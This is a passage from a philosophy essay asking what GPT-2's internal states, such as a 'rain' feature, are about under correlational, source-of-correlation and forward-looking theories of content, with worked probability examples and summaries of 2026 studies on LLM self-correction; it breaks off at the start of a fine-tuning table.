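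If the state followed the weather, the researchers could rule out that it was only about what the report said. It could still be about a more complicated property of the text, such as containing more signs of rain than of dry weather. A text-only network calculates every activation from text, so each state perfectly follows some property of the text. Dretske's argument from a growing list of cues would support the view that the state is about the weather, but critics can give the same reply as before.

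The researchers could clarify the remaining disagreement with a third set of documents. They would count how often each document occurs in the first set and write a program that produces documents with the same frequencies, without simulating any weather. A network trained on this set would learn the same predictions as one trained on the first. If both networks also started with the same weights and received the same documents in the same order, their final weights would be identical. No test of the two networks could then show that only one had states about the weather.

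Someone who bases content on history can still distinguish them. In the first set, but not the third, the weather explains why wet streets, canceled matches and raincoats occur together, which makes it an earlier cause of the weights. The text screens off the weather, but the weather is still a cause. Pretraining can therefore select a state for tracking the weather in this sense, even though the loss depends only on text.

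GPT-2's two rain states would probably get different results in such a test. One promotes "bows", and spelling would explain its influence even if the training texts were all fiction. The other promotes "humidity" and is a better candidate for content about the weather.

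## Theories that locate content in the source of correlations

On some theories of content, a state gets its content from what it correlates with, or from whatever explains those correlations. It doesn't matter on these theories that GPT-2 never got food, points or approval for having a state that correlates with humid weather. They therefore fit pretraining more easily than Dretske's theory does, since they don't depend on whether a lower loss counts as a reward. But a state in a language model correlates with many things, including the wording of the text, what its writer believed, and the weather.

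### The cause that shares the most information

The psychologist Marius Usher set out one such theory in *A Statistical Referential Theory of Content* (2001). On this theory, a state doesn't represent whatever causes it on a particular occasion. Among the kinds of thing that can cause it, it represents the one that shares the most information with it. For a state $R$ and a candidate cause $E$, the score is

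$$\log_2 \frac{P(R\mid E)}{P(R)}.$$

The score is positive if $E$ makes the state more likely to be active and zero if $E$ makes no difference. Since $P(R)$ is the same for every candidate, the candidate that makes $R$ most likely gets the highest score.

This allows for frequent error. Usher (2004), in *Comment on Ryder’s SINBAD Neurosemantics*, mentions a vulnerable animal whose danger state is active far more often than there is danger. Suppose there is danger at 1 percent of moments and harmless rustling at 30 percent. If the state is active 95 percent of the time in danger and 20 percent of the time during rustling, the animal has about six false alarms for every true one. Danger still gets the higher score, so the state represents danger and the false alarms are mistakes. Dretske's theory can't easily count them as mistakes, because the state never made danger certain.

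Artiga and Sebastián explain in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation* that Usher adds a second condition, which compares states instead of causes. A brain might have one state that responds to dogs and another that responds to all mammals. Only the first represents dogs, because a dog is more likely to be present when that state is active than when the other is.

This condition allows only one state to represent a given thing. Artiga and Sebastián object that visual and auditory networks can both represent the path of the same moving object. GPT-2 poses a similar problem. Each layer adds its results to the activations it received and passes on the sum, so nearly the same rain feature may appear at several layers. Under this condition, the feature could represent rain at one layer at most.

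Weissglass (2020), in *Greatest surprise reduction semantics*, offers a later theory that also uses information theory to account for error.

To apply Usher's score to a language model, suppose that a state $R$ is active in 30 percent of a large collection of passages about the weather:

| Candidate cause | Chance that $R$ is active | Score in bits |
|---|---|---|
| The wording says that it rained | 0.90 | 1.58 |
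| The writer believes that it rained | 0.85 | 1.50 |
| It rained | 0.80 | 1.42 |

By Usher's rule, the state represents that the text says it rained. It therefore makes no mistake about the false report from Cairo.

### Why the text scores highest

The order of these scores isn't an accident. In this example, rain affects the state only through the writer's belief, and the belief affects it only through the text. Each step can lose information about the rain, and no later step can restore it. Information theorists call this the data-processing inequality. If $I$ is the average information that two variables share, then

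$$I(\text{rain};R)\;\le\; I(\text{belief};R)\;\le\; I(\text{text};R).$$

A similar limit applies to the individual scores. Suppose a quarter of the passages say that it rained, and that the state is active in 90 percent of these and 10 percent of the others, which makes 30 percent overall. If the passages about rainy days say so 87.5 percent of the time, then

$$P(R\mid\text{rain}) = 0.875\times0.90 + 0.125\times0.10 = 0.80.$$

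This is a weighted average of 0.90 and 0.10, so it can't be higher than 0.90. Even if writers reported every shower, rain would only tie with the wording.

A second problem is that the condition *it rained and the text says so* also has a chance of 0.90 and a score of 1.58, so it ties with the wording. Ryder (2006), in *On thinking of kinds*, describes the general difficulty. A state always correlates best with a thing in ideal conditions, so a theory based on correlation will tend to give it a content like *gold in good light* instead of *gold*. Excluding the light because it merely helps us recognize gold would be circular, since if the state did mean *gold in good light*, the light would be part of what it was about.

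A question can score higher than the thing it asks about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that "What kind of animal is named 'Fido'?" can make someone think of dogs when no dog is present. If the prompt "What falls from clouds?" activated $R$ 95 percent of the time, it would score 1.66 bits, more than any candidate in the table. On a strict reading of the rule, the state would then be about that question.

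The textual condition that makes a state most likely isn't always simple. In the simulated town, it rains on half of the days, and the documents mention wet streets on 80 percent of wet days and 10 percent of dry days. Suppose the same rates hold for canceled matches and for umbrellas, and a state is active whenever a document mentions at least two of these three signs. The chance that the state is active is then about 0.90 if it rained, but only 0.87 if the document mentions wet streets, and the same for each of the other signs. Rain therefore makes the state more likely than any single sign does. Only the combined condition *at least two of these three signs* makes it more likely than rain does, with a chance of 1. With real texts, such a condition might take pages to write down, so the result depends on whether conditions like this count as candidates.

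### Limiting the candidates

Eliasmith (2000), in *How Neurons Mean*, starts from a similar rule. The referent of a neural state is the set of causally related events on which the state statistically depends most "under all stimulus conditions." The blowfly neuron H1, for example, responds to horizontal movement across the visual field. It also responds when an experimenter flashes several lights in quick succession to create an illusion of movement. But across all conditions it depends most on horizontal velocity, so by this rule it misrepresents the flashes as movement.

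The requirement of a causal relation rules out some strange candidates for what a brain state represents. If you and I look at the same cat, my brain state may correlate better with yours than with the cat. But Eliasmith identifies causes by the transfer of energy, and no energy passes from your brain state to mine, so mine does not represent yours.

Energy does pass from one neuron to the next, however, so the rule seems to imply that most brain states are about other brain states. Eliasmith therefore adds that a state can't refer to something if the brain's own computation accounts for the dependence between them. When you reach for a pen, for instance, one part of your brain predicts what signals will come back from your arm, so that you can slow down in time. The prediction depends most closely on those signals, but computation links the two, so the prediction refers to the position of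 the arm instead.

In GPT-2, Eliasmith's restriction rules out activations in earlier layers, which would otherwise be the best candidates for what a later state is about. Whether it also rules out the text depends on where the computation begins. If the computation begins at the first layer, the text is an outside cause and is the best remaining candidate, at 1.58 bits. If the text is part of the computation, as it may seem to be when a model is processing its own earlier output, the best remaining candidate is the writer's belief, at 1.50 bits. Rain is the best remaining candidate only if the writer's thinking also counts as part of the computation, and the restriction gives no reason to count it.

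Artiga and Sebastián criticize the restriction on other grounds. Many people think that computation operates on representations. If so, we would have to know which states are representations before we could apply the restriction. It also fails to rule out outside causes such as light as candidates for what a state represents, and it wrongly excludes brain states that represent other states of the brain or body.

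Eliasmith anticipates the objection that a state could be about the photons that bounce off a dog rather than the dog itself. He replies that the dog is a much simpler candidate than the relevant set of photons, and that the system uses the state to ascribe properties that photons can't have, such as being vicious. He also points out that the state depends on the dog's sound, smell and feel as well as its look. A critic could combine the photons, sound waves and molecules into one set, but the dog is the source of everything in it.

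These are sensible reasons, but they aren't part of the rule. Eliasmith prefers the dog because it explains why the members of the set go together, even though the combined set may have the higher statistical dependence.

Robert Rupert's Best Test Theory, from 1999, limits the candidates for a state's content to natural kinds. As Artiga and Sebastián describe the theory, a state represents the natural kind whose members are most efficient at causing it, so Rupert compares only the values of $P(R\mid E)$. He defines natural kinds broadly, to include any kind that is interesting and useful in a successful science without appeal to mental content.

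This makes the weather more likely to qualify. Rain is a meteorological kind, but *a writer's belief that it rained* and *a text that says it rained* both involve content, so they are excluded. Rain then has the highest value, 0.80, unless snow or some other kind has a higher one.

The letters r-a-i-n are harder to exclude, because one can identify them without knowing what they mean. If they count as a natural kind because there is a science of letter patterns, they may score higher than the rain. But if they are not a natural kind, even GPT-2's state that promotes "bows" cannot represent spelling. Artiga and Sebastián raise the same dilemma about photons and early stages of vision. Counting these as natural kinds brings back the problem, and excluding them by definition is wrong because people sometimes represent them.

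### What explains the correlations

Dan Ryder's theory centers on what explains the correlations. Birds tend to have both beaks and feathers because they share an evolutionary history. Samples of water share many properties because of their molecular structure, and screwdrivers resemble one another because people make them for the same job. Ryder calls whatever explains such a cluster of properties a source of correlation. Kinds of events can be sources too, so rain would qualify.

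The theory includes a hypothesis about how the brain finds these sources. Pyramidal cells, the most common neurons in the cerebral cortex, receive their inputs through several branching structures called dendrites. Ryder proposes that each main dendrite adjusts its connections until it contributes as much to the cell's output as the others do. The hypothesis is called SINBAD, for Set of INteracting BAckpropagating Dendrites.

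Suppose a cell has two dendrites. One gets a signal when there is a green ball, and the other when there is a whistle. By chance, both occur at once and each dendrite contributes 40 units, so their connections don't change. Next time there is a ball but no whistle, so the first dendrite contributes 40 units and the second none, and the first weakens its connection to the ball signal. Because balls and whistles are unrelated, the dendrites' contributions will never match reliably, whatever strengths their connections have.

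If the first dendrite also gets a signal for beaks and the second gets one for feathers, they can match by relying on those signals and ignoring the others. The cell then responds to birds, although neither dendrite gets a signal for birds. More complicated combinations also work. One dendrite might become active for a bird or George Washington but not both, and the other for things that are both round and silvery. These conditions go together because of the American quarter.

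No reward is involved, and Ryder considers this an advantage because people and animals can learn to recognize new things just by observing them. Some psychological evidence supports the emphasis on clusters. People are usually bad at noticing that two features go together, but much better when several features all predict one another. Usher doubts that real neurons could follow this exact rule, since each dendrite would have to adjust to how many other dendrites the cell has, but thinks the brain may use a similar principle.

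Ryder says that a cell represents the source that explains how well its dendrites now match each other. For example, a dog that looks like a cat might activate a cell that has been learning to respond to cats. The dog makes one dendrite rely on the wrong features, so the dendrites match less well until the cell's responses to more cats correct the error. The dog affected the cell's development but doesn't help explain why its dendrites match, so the cell represents only cats. If cats and dogs both explained the match, the cell would be equivocal, treating two kinds as one.

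This rule also gives a plausible result for Dretske's bird. A SINBAD cell in the bird's brain might have one dendrite that receives signals about wing pattern and another that receives signals about taste. Monarchs explain why the orange-and-black pattern goes with a foul taste. A viceroy has the pattern without the taste, so eating one worsens the match between the dendrites, as the dog did for the cat cell. The cell therefore represents monarchs, and the taste serves as another signal instead of a punishment. On Usher's rule, monarchs and viceroys tie if the bird can't tell them apart.

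### Whether the source is the rain

Explaining a correlation is different from having the highest score. In the simulated town, 45 percent of all documents mention wet streets and 45 percent mention a canceled match. If the two were unrelated, about 20 percent of documents would mention both, but 32.5 percent do. On wet days, 64 percent mention both, and on dry days 1 percent do, which are the rates expected if the two mentions are unrelated once the weather is fixed ($0.8 \times 0.8$ and $0.1 \times 0.1$). Once you know the weather, knowing that a document mentions wet streets doesn't help you predict whether it mentions a canceled match. The weather therefore accounts for the whole correlation, even though some property of the text would have a higher score.

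In this town the signs depend directly on the weather, but what real writers mention depends on what they believe. Suppose that one writer in ten is wrong about the weather, on wet and dry days alike. If you know that it rained, learning that a document mentions wet streets still makes a mention of a canceled match more likely, because it suggests that the writer knew about the rain. In terms of covariance, the weather now accounts for only 64 percent of the correlation. The writer's belief accounts for all of it, so the belief is the source of correlation within a single writer's text.

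If two people write independently about the same day, their beliefs match 82 percent of the time because both depend on the weather. A language model can use this agreement when a news story quotes several witnesses, or when the model has learned about a storm from one document and has to predict another. So Ryder's rule best supports content about rain when a model has drawn on many independent accounts. For a diary entry about an ordinary afternoon, the rule favors content about what the writer believed.

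Ryder also claims an advantage here over Dretske. According to Ryder, Dretske agreed in correspondence that his own theory has difficulty with anything distal.

### Next-token prediction and Ryder's learning rule

Neither SINBAD nor pretraining needs rewards or labels, and both exploit the fact that one part of the input predicts another. They differ in several ways:

| | Ryder's rule | Next-token prediction |
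|---|---|---|
| What determines the error | How far one dendrite's activity differs from the other dendrites' | The probability the network gave to the next token |
| Target | Other dendrites' activity, which changes as they learn | A token in the text, which is fixed |
| What changes | Connections on one cell | Weights throughout the network |
| Useful regularities | Inputs that reliably predict one another | Anything that helps to predict the next token |
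| Origin of the system's purpose | Natural selection | Engineers |

For content, the most important difference between a SINBAD cell and GPT-2 is which regularities are useful to each. A SINBAD cell succeeds by responding to something that several of its inputs have in common. GPT-2 can reduce its loss by learning that "rain" often comes before "coat", whether or not anything else goes with them. Its weather state might owe its influence to many signs of rain that predict one another, which would make it resemble a SINBAD cell. But its state for "bows" could have been useful for spelling a single word.

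A SINBAD cell that has found a source improves its own match even if no other part of the brain uses the result, whereas gradient descent doesn't shape a state that has no effect on the output. Pretraining does have one advantage over a system in which parts only match each other, which is that the text supplies a target from outside. Two dendrites that never became active would match perfectly, but GPT-2 can't reduce its loss by ignoring the text. (Ryder suggests that inactive cells grow new connections in search of correlations, and eventually die if they find none.)

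Ryder's theory requires more than this kind of learning, however, because a network can match part of the world in structure without representing it. The network must also have the function of matching it. Ryder holds that evolution gave the cortex a general function of building models, and that learning gives each model its particular subject. He compares the cortex to a machine that takes in any object, makes a mold from it and produces a small copy. The copy is a model of whatever object went in, even if the machine's designer never thought of it. Ryder's dissertation, *Neurosemantics* (2002), states the general view that a model's content depends on the machine's design and its history of interaction with its surroundings.

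GPT-2 also came from a general procedure, and its engineers didn't have to think about rain. But its surroundings during training consisted of text. When a person makes a model airplane from photographs, Ryder counts the airplane as what the person copied. If someone fed a photograph to the copying machine, though, it would produce a small model of a piece of paper.

Whether GPT-2 is more like the person or the machine depends on what its training procedure is for. If the function is just to predict text, GPT-2 models the text itself. A defender of the comparison with the cortex could answer that engineers kept using next-token prediction because the resulting models did well on texts they hadn't seen, and that the models did well because they picked up the common causes behind many texts. Finding sources of correlation would then help explain why the procedure survived, as Ryder thinks it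 does for the cortex. This would be easier to believe if researchers showed that models that track such sources do better than equally accurate models that store the patterns separately. Even then, the sources could be writers' beliefs.

Usher thinks the appeal to function is unnecessary. Evolution may explain why the cortex is good at prediction, but it doesn't explain why one cell represents cats and another dogs. The cat cell would have been just as useful for prediction if it had come to respond to dogs. In Usher's view, a cell's present statistical relations fix its content, regardless of the brain's history. An accidental duplicate of a person would then have thoughts with content from the start, and so would the file of random numbers that matches GPT-2's weights, if other systems with the same statistical relations do. It therefore doesn't matter that GPT-2 didn't evolve. But this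 view also gives up Ryder's way of choosing between the rain and the text, since the present statistics favor the text.

### Several sources

Many states respond to more than one thing. GPT-2 processes "it rained" in weather reports, but also "bullets rained down". Suppose a state is active for 80 percent of cases of real rain and 79 percent of cases where people describe bullets or other things as raining down. Under the strict form of Usher's rule, the state represents only rain, because of a difference of one percentage point.

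Rupert allows for such cases. Artiga and Sebastián report that, on his account, a state has disjunctive content if two or more kinds are about equally good at causing it and all other kinds are much worse. The state would then represent *rain or things like falling bullets*.

But this exception also turns some errors into correct representations. Artiga and Sebastián give the example of droneflies, which are harmless but look like honeybees. A predator that avoids both seems to mistake droneflies for bees. But if both cause its warning state equally often, then under Rupert's exception the state represents either insect, and the predator makes no mistake. If bees evolve to look less like typical bees, the state may even represent droneflies instead of bees. Rupert seems willing to accept such results. He suggests that if a female animal's mating state responds more reliably to males of another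 species than to males of her own, it may represent the other species. Artiga and Sebastián reply that this makes her behavior hard to explain.

They also object that killing some bees could change what a predator's state represents, but this is less convincing. The probability that a bee activates the state doesn't depend on how many bees there are. Killing bees would change how often the state is right, but Usher's first condition doesn't depend on that.

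Another approach is to ask which source supplied most of the information. Philosophers who study names often say that people keep a mental file of information about each person they know of. On a view that goes back to Gareth Evans, a file is about its dominant causal source, the person most of its information comes from, even if some comes from somebody else.

Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, consider mental files as a way to understand names in AI systems. Their main example is SmartCredit, an imaginary network that gives a bank customer called Lucie a credit score of 550. SmartCredit learned from millions of old cases that human assessors had scored, and it calculated Lucie's score from a list of about 100,000 numbers. Suppose the bank accidentally took 70,000 of these numbers from another customer's data. If the score is about the dominant source of the data, SmartCredit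 has arguably scored the other customer, and the mistake lies in putting Lucie's name on the result. On the same view, if only 300 of the numbers came from the other customer's data, the score would be about Lucie but might be inaccurate.

This approach works best when the sources are separate, as the two customers are. It is less useful for rain, because all the information about the weather comes through the writer's belief. One could say that the rain or the writer supplied all of it, and comparing how much each contributed won't decide between them. SmartCredit's training raises the same problem. A past customer's financial record influenced the assessor's judgment, which was the training target, so appealing to the "dominant source" doesn't settle whether 550 is about Lucie's finances or about how an assessor would judge them.

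### Fiction, and states without a source

A novel can describe rain that never fell. This doesn't affect the probability that real rain activates the state, so Usher can treat fictional rain like the animal's false alarms. But the novelist's decision to make it rain is a real cause of the passage, and the passage will usually reflect that decision at least as faithfully as a report reflects a belief. In a model trained mostly on novels, the state might therefore represent such decisions.

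Ryder's theory gives a better answer if we distinguish rain in general from a particular shower. A novelist mentions wet streets and umbrellas on the same page because they occur together in real life, and they occur together in real life because of rain. No particular shower explains why they appear together in the novel. A state that detects this cluster could represent rain as a kind, in novels as well as in news reports, without representing that it rained on any particular day.

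Dragons are more difficult. In stories they often have scales, breathe fire and guard treasure, but these features occur together because storytellers copied one another, not because real dragons have them. Ryder's rule therefore seems to make the dragon state about a storytelling tradition. One could say instead that the dragon state combines other contents, as a thought of a unicorn might combine *horse* and *horn*. That would require the network to have built the dragon state from states for scales, fire and so on, which researchers could investigate. Usher's rule has no obvious place for dragons either, since they can't cause anything.

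Some states may have no source outside the text. For example, a network could have a state that is active whenever a word repeats an earlier one. Contracts repeat words for precision, songs for rhythm, and recipes because they keep mentioning the same ingredients. No one thing explains all this repetition, so Ryder's theory would give the state either no content or a long list of contents. Usher's rule gives the simple answer that the state represents repetition. The rule's bias toward text is a problem for the rain state but an advantage here, because the network needs to detect repetition in the text.

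## Theories that locate content in the correction of errors

Dretske and Ryder derive a state's content from the past, and Usher derives it from present statistics. Buckner (2022), in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, derives it from the future, holding that a state represents whatever it is on course to indicate as the thinker keeps correcting mistakes.

### Where a state is heading

On Dretske's theory, the bird can't mistake anything for a monarch while it is still learning, because its state has to be accurate during learning. Buckner objects that learners make mistakes throughout learning, and that experts keep improving for decades. Dretske could require only that the state be usually accurate, but a state that usually occurs with flies also usually occurs with prey and with small dark specks, and reward doesn't determine which of these it represents.

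Buckner's three-year-old daughter saw her first tiger at a zoo and said, "Look at the big kitty!" The natural explanation is that she mistook the tiger for a cat. But she had never been able to tell cats from tigers, so judging by her past, the mental state behind her remark indicated something like *cat or tiger*. Buckner defends the natural explanation by noting that, like most children, she can be expected to learn of her mistake and eventually tell the two apart.

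Let $N$ be an internal state, $F$ the features it indicates now, and $E$ the thinker's environment. If $N$ changes at all, properly working error correction makes it likely that $N$ will come to indicate a property $F^{+}$ better in $E$. This property $F^{+}$ is the content of $N$.

Suppose the girl's state leads her to expect a meow, and that the strength of this expectation, $p$, is $w_1$ for fur plus $w_2$ for small size. If every furry animal she has met was a small cat, both weights might be 0.5. She then expects a meow with strength 1 from a cat and 0.5 from a tiger. After each animal, the weight of every feature it has changes by

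$$\Delta w = 0.2\,(t - p),$$

where $t$ is 1 if the animal meowed and 0 if it didn't. The silent tiger lowers $w_1$ to 0.4. The next cat produces an expectation of only 0.9, and its meow raises the weights to 0.42 and 0.52. If she keeps meeting both animals, $w_1$ approaches 0 and $w_2$ approaches 1, and the state stops responding to tigers. On Buckner's theory, it already represented cats when it was still half active for tigers.

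This may look circular, as if the girl had to know what her state will come to represent before she could notice an error. Buckner replies that she only has to compare what she expects with what she perceives. Someone who takes a plastic decoy for a duck expects it to quack. When it doesn't, the failed expectation changes the weights. This doesn't require anyone to know where the changes will lead, or any future event to affect the present.

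Buckner's model for this process is Mark Gluck and Catherine Myers's theory of the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory. The theory describes a network that predicts its own next input and learns from the difference between the prediction and the actual input. Because the network has fewer internal units than inputs, it has to treat situations alike when they predict the same things. Buckner thinks its states will therefore tend to settle on natural kinds, whose features reliably go together. Ryder's theory also relies on such clusters of features, but fixes a cell's content by what explained the cell's past success in matching them.

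### Frogs and ravens

A frog that snaps at flies will also snap at BB pellets, and some frogs apparently never learn to stop. Buckner concludes that the state controlling the frog's tongue doesn't represent flies in the forward-looking sense, since nothing the frog can learn would make it track flies better. The state may still have a simpler kind of content that comes from evolution. If an animal stopped snapping at pellets after swallowing a few, its state would represent flies in the forward-looking sense, because learning would be making it track them better.

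Buckner also applies the theory to a dispute about ravens. Ravens guard the food they hide more carefully when another raven is watching. Some researchers think ravens represent what other ravens can see, while others think ravens respond only to where another raven's head and eyes are pointing.

In 2016, Bugnyar, Reber and Buckner taught ravens to look through a peephole to find food that a person was hiding. The ravens later hid food of their own while a peephole was open and a loudspeaker played the sounds of another raven. They saw no other raven, but they guarded their food as if one were watching. The ravens could extend their state to a new cue that did not involve eyes, so Buckner concludes that it had represented seeing all along, though not all the skeptics accept this.

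The state might also have been heading towards *risk of theft*, which would explain the result just as well. Researchers could test this with a competitor that can see the food but can't reach it. If the ravens learned to relax, *risk of theft* would be the better candidate. The theory thus makes some disputes about content testable, which is an advantage over Dretske's treatment of the disjunction problem. But it can distinguish two candidates only if the animal could learn to respond to them differently.

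Learning may also lead a state toward more than one content. Buckner allows that a child's state could lie midway between *cat* and *tiger* and later split in two. The theory then gives no definite answer about the child's present mistake, though Buckner regards such cases as questions for research.

### Errors that the system can detect

In *Interaction and Representation*, the psychologist Mark Bickhard makes a related argument that a state represents something *for* a system only if the system itself could detect that the state was wrong. Theories like Dretske's fail this test. A biologist can compare a frog's present state with the history of frogs and conclude that the frog has made a mistake, but the frog can't make that comparison.

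Bickhard's account starts from what a system is ready to do. When a frog sees a fly, its state indicates that it can flick its tongue and eat, and that doing so will put it in a certain internal state. If it flicks its tongue but doesn't enter that state, the indication was false, and the failure can affect what the frog does next. Bickhard avoids circularity by making the expected outcome an internal state, which the frog can reach or fail to reach without representing anything outside itself.

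A drawback of this theory is that the frog represents an opportunity to eat, not a fly. Bickhard accepts this and says that what we ordinarily call representations of flies only help to set up such expectations. He says the same of trained neural networks, which sort inputs into classes but don't represent what in the world produced them.

*Error detection is not necessary for representation*, a paper in *Mind & Language*, argues that this demand is unmotivated and too strong, because it excludes representations that scientists use to explain visual illusions. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, for example, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, even after you have measured them. It is natural to say that your visual system misrepresents their lengths, even if it cannot detect the error. Bickhard could reply that you detected the error with a ruler. But then one part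 of you misrepresents the lengths and another part detects the error, so whether the system can detect its own error depends on how large a system one considers.

This objection applies less to Buckner's theory, because the theory covers only one kind of content and leaves room for simpler kinds. But it requires more of the thinker than Bickhard's theory does, since the thinker must both detect errors and tend to change so that it makes them less often.

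### Training, and weights that no longer change

In GPT-2's pretraining, a program outside the network calculates the loss and uses it to change the weights. The activations that produce a prediction are the same whether its loss turns out to be large or small. By Bickhard's standard, the training program, not the network, detects the error.

One could count the training program as part of the learner, just as the processes that change connections in a child's brain are part of the child. Pretraining then looks much like Buckner's model of the hippocampus, because the network predicts its own data and learns from the difference between the prediction and the data. Buckner excludes supervised learning, arguing that whoever supplies the right answers has already done the work that a theory of content should explain. But GPT-2 can learn that "coat" came next without anyone labeling the data.

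Even so, the corrections come only from text. If a false report of rain in Cairo is followed by a description of people putting on sunglasses, GPT-2's predictions will be less accurate, and training will make its rain state rely less on such reports. Training won't correct the state if all the text that follows agrees with the false report. Training therefore pushes the state to track whatever condition best predicts text. That condition could be more than the wording of a single report, but GPT-2 never encounters rain apart from text, so its training can't separate *rain* from *text with many signs of rain*. Buckner says that we shouldn't ascribe contents that go beyond what a thinker could ever learn to discriminate, which favors *text with many signs of rain* as the content.

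After training, engineers usually freeze the weights and run the network without the training program. A copy of GPT-2 can then process a million false reports and its rain state will still respond in the same way, just as the frog never stops snapping at pellets.

In *BI 142 Cameron Buckner*, an episode of the podcast Brain Inspired, the host asked Buckner about similar cases, including a model with frozen weights that answers a hundred questions correctly and an old neighbor who can't be taught anything. Buckner answered that less flexible learners at least have different contents. He added that what matters is how a system would respond, given its present dispositions to learn, if it could explore its surroundings without limit, not its actual future. A frozen network has no disposition to change its weights, so on this answer it seems to have no forward-looking content.

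That result is hard to accept when applied to people. Someone with severe damage to the hippocampus may be almost unable to form new memories, but can still think about cats and mistake a fox for a cat in bad light. If their thoughts keep their content, losing the ability to learn can't be enough to remove it.

### Models that check their own answers

A network with frozen weights can still correct itself. Reasoning models, for example, backtrack within one answer, and a chatbot may withdraw a claim when someone asks it to check.

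In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) gave 7,227 trivia questions to Gemma 3 27B, a Google model. They then showed the model each of its answers, asked whether the answer was correct, and let it answer again. Its accuracy rose from 75.5 to 79.2 percent. It accepted 98 percent of its correct answers but also 68 percent of its wrong ones. When it rejected a wrong answer, it nearly always gave a different one, though only about a third of the changed answers were right.

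They also trained a probe on the activations at the line break just after each answer, before the request to check it. The probe predicted which wrong answers Gemma would reject, with a score of 0.958. This score is the chance that the probe ranks a randomly chosen rejected answer above a randomly chosen accepted one, so guessing would give 0.5. The best prediction from Gemma's outputs, including its stated confidence, scored 0.715.

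Gemma also appears to use these activations. When Kumaran and colleagues replaced the tokens of the answer with uninformative averages, Gemma could hardly distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. Restoring the original activations only at the line break, at one layer, recovered about 74 percent of this ability. Removing only those activations from an otherwise normal run had no effect, probably because the end of the answer carries the same information.

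So Gemma has a state that accompanies its rejection of an answer and can cause that rejection. This comes much closer to meeting Bickhard's requirement than anything in pretraining does. But Gemma compares its answer only with what training has stored in its weights. If those weights lead it to accept a false claim about the weather in Cairo, it will probably accept the claim again when it checks. A model has a better claim to detect errors in Bickhard's sense when it runs a program it has written and gets an error message instead of the result it expected, because something outside its weights determines whether it gets that result.

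Other signals of error may have no effect. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) used a probe to predict whether a model's written reasoning would reach a wrong answer to a mathematics problem. For one small model, the probe scored 0.95 at the end of the reasoning and, on a smaller sample, 0.79 after the first step. Yet the model's stated confidence averaged 4.55 out of 5 when it was wrong and 4.87 when it was right.

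Two models lost 3 percentage points of accuracy when they retried every problem, and gained only 1 point when they retried just the problems they had got wrong. Changing activations along the probe's direction raised accuracy by at most 4 points. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the signal is a readout that plays no causal part in the reasoning.

Their evidence doesn't fully support this conclusion. Copying activations from correct reasoning into incorrect reasoning sometimes reduced accuracy to zero, but such a crude change could ruin the output even if the model does use the signal. The probe may also respond partly to how hard a problem is. For several models, it gave higher error scores to wrong attempts than to right attempts at the same problem, but not for the one reasoning model they tested. Still, the results are a reason not to treat a probe's success as the model's own detection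 of an error. *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (2026) makes a similar point with a case in which a classifier trained on a model's internal states scored 0.85 at detecting the model's errors, while the model's own assessment scored 0.74.

Models may also handle inserted errors better than their own. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, inserted mistakes such as "3 + 4 = 6" into the reasoning of several models. On school mathematics problems, three versions of DeepSeek-R1 still gave the right final answer in 55 to 78 percent of cases without ever correcting the mistake in their reasoning. Without inserted mistakes, the models reasoned wrongly but still reached the right final answer in less than 2 percent of all cases. The weakest of the three reasoned wrongly in 17.5 percent of cases and gave the right final answer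 in about a ninth of these.

For Buckner, the importance of a model's self-correction depends on what it changes. If Gemma withdraws the claim that it rained in Cairo, its answer changes but its weights do not, so it can make the same mistake when asked again in a new conversation. The girl at the zoo, by contrast, changed how her state would respond to the next tiger. Revising an answer is therefore not enough for forward-looking content unless the correction also changes how the model's states respond to later parts of the same text.

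### Training that may never happen

Forward-looking content seems to depend on events that may never happen. A child who dies tomorrow will never learn to tell cats from tigers, but she can still mistake a tiger for a cat today. Buckner's appeal to dispositions handles this case because the child is disposed to learn from her mistakes even if she never gets the chance, just as a glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it.

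The reply works for the child because her brain and surroundings largely determine how she would learn, but a file of frozen weights doesn't determine how the network would. One company could train a copy of GPT-2 on weather station records, and another could train a copy on fantasy novels. The rain state would come to track measured rainfall in the first copy and storytelling conventions in the second. If both companies cancel their plans, nothing in the file determines which of these the state would have come to track.

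A defender could specify that only more of the original training counts. GPT-2's rain state would then represent whatever it would come to indicate if pretraining continued on similar text. This gives a definite answer, and the file of random numbers that matches GPT-2's weights would get the same answer if we imagined the same training for it. But the random file was never trained, so somebody has to choose which training to imagine. For GPT-2, that choice is based on how engineers actually trained it, so a theory that defines content by the results of further training still depends on the network's history.

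## What happens to content when training continues or the context changes

A theory that bases content on history needs to specify which part of that history determines content. In Dretske's 1981 theory, it is the learning period. Suppose a child's parents point out dogs to her and correct her mistakes until one of her internal states is active only when she sees a dog. Later, a fox at dusk activates the same state. On this theory, the state keeps the content it acquired during the learning period, so she has mistaken the fox for a dog.

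### When learning ends

Fodor objected that nothing principled marks the end of learning, since the parents just correct the child less and less often. Yet the child makes a mistake if the fox turns up after learning has ended, while a fox that turns up earlier helps to determine what her state means. Fodor also objected that a fox would have activated the state during the lessons if one had come by. So the lessons arguably produced a state that indicates *dog or fox*, even though no fox happened to appear.

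According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Fodor raised a related problem for theories that appeal to normal conditions. Even if a state means *dog* in good light, why does it still mean *dog* in bad light, when other things activate it too? One can also ask why a state's content today should depend on what it indicated during lessons years ago.

Dretske's 1988 theory handles some of these problems better, because functions can outlast the conditions that produced them. The absent foxes also matter less, because a fox that never came didn't help give the state its role. But the first objection remains. Recruitment has no clear end either, because rewards and disappointments keep adjusting an animal's connections for as long as it can learn.

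A neural network's learning ends exactly at the last update, but developers decide when to stop, often because of cost, and they can resume a month later. Whether a false report of rain counts as training data or as an error then depends on whether the training program is running, even though the activations are identical. Successive training stages therefore bring back Fodor's first objection. Anyone can test his second point by running the trained network on look-alikes that never appeared in its training data.

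### From rain to rain or snow

Suppose that after pretraining, a network has a state with an activation of 1 for rain and 0 for snow, and a weight of 1 from this state to "raincoat". (Whether the state is about the weather or the text doesn't matter here.) A road authority then fine-tunes the network to predict "slippery" after reports of rain and reports of snow alike. The weight from the state to "slippery" starts at 0. If the reports alternate, the update rules from the two-layer example, with a step size of 0.1, give these results:

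| Rounds of fine-tuning | Response to rain | Response to snow | Weight to "slippery" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
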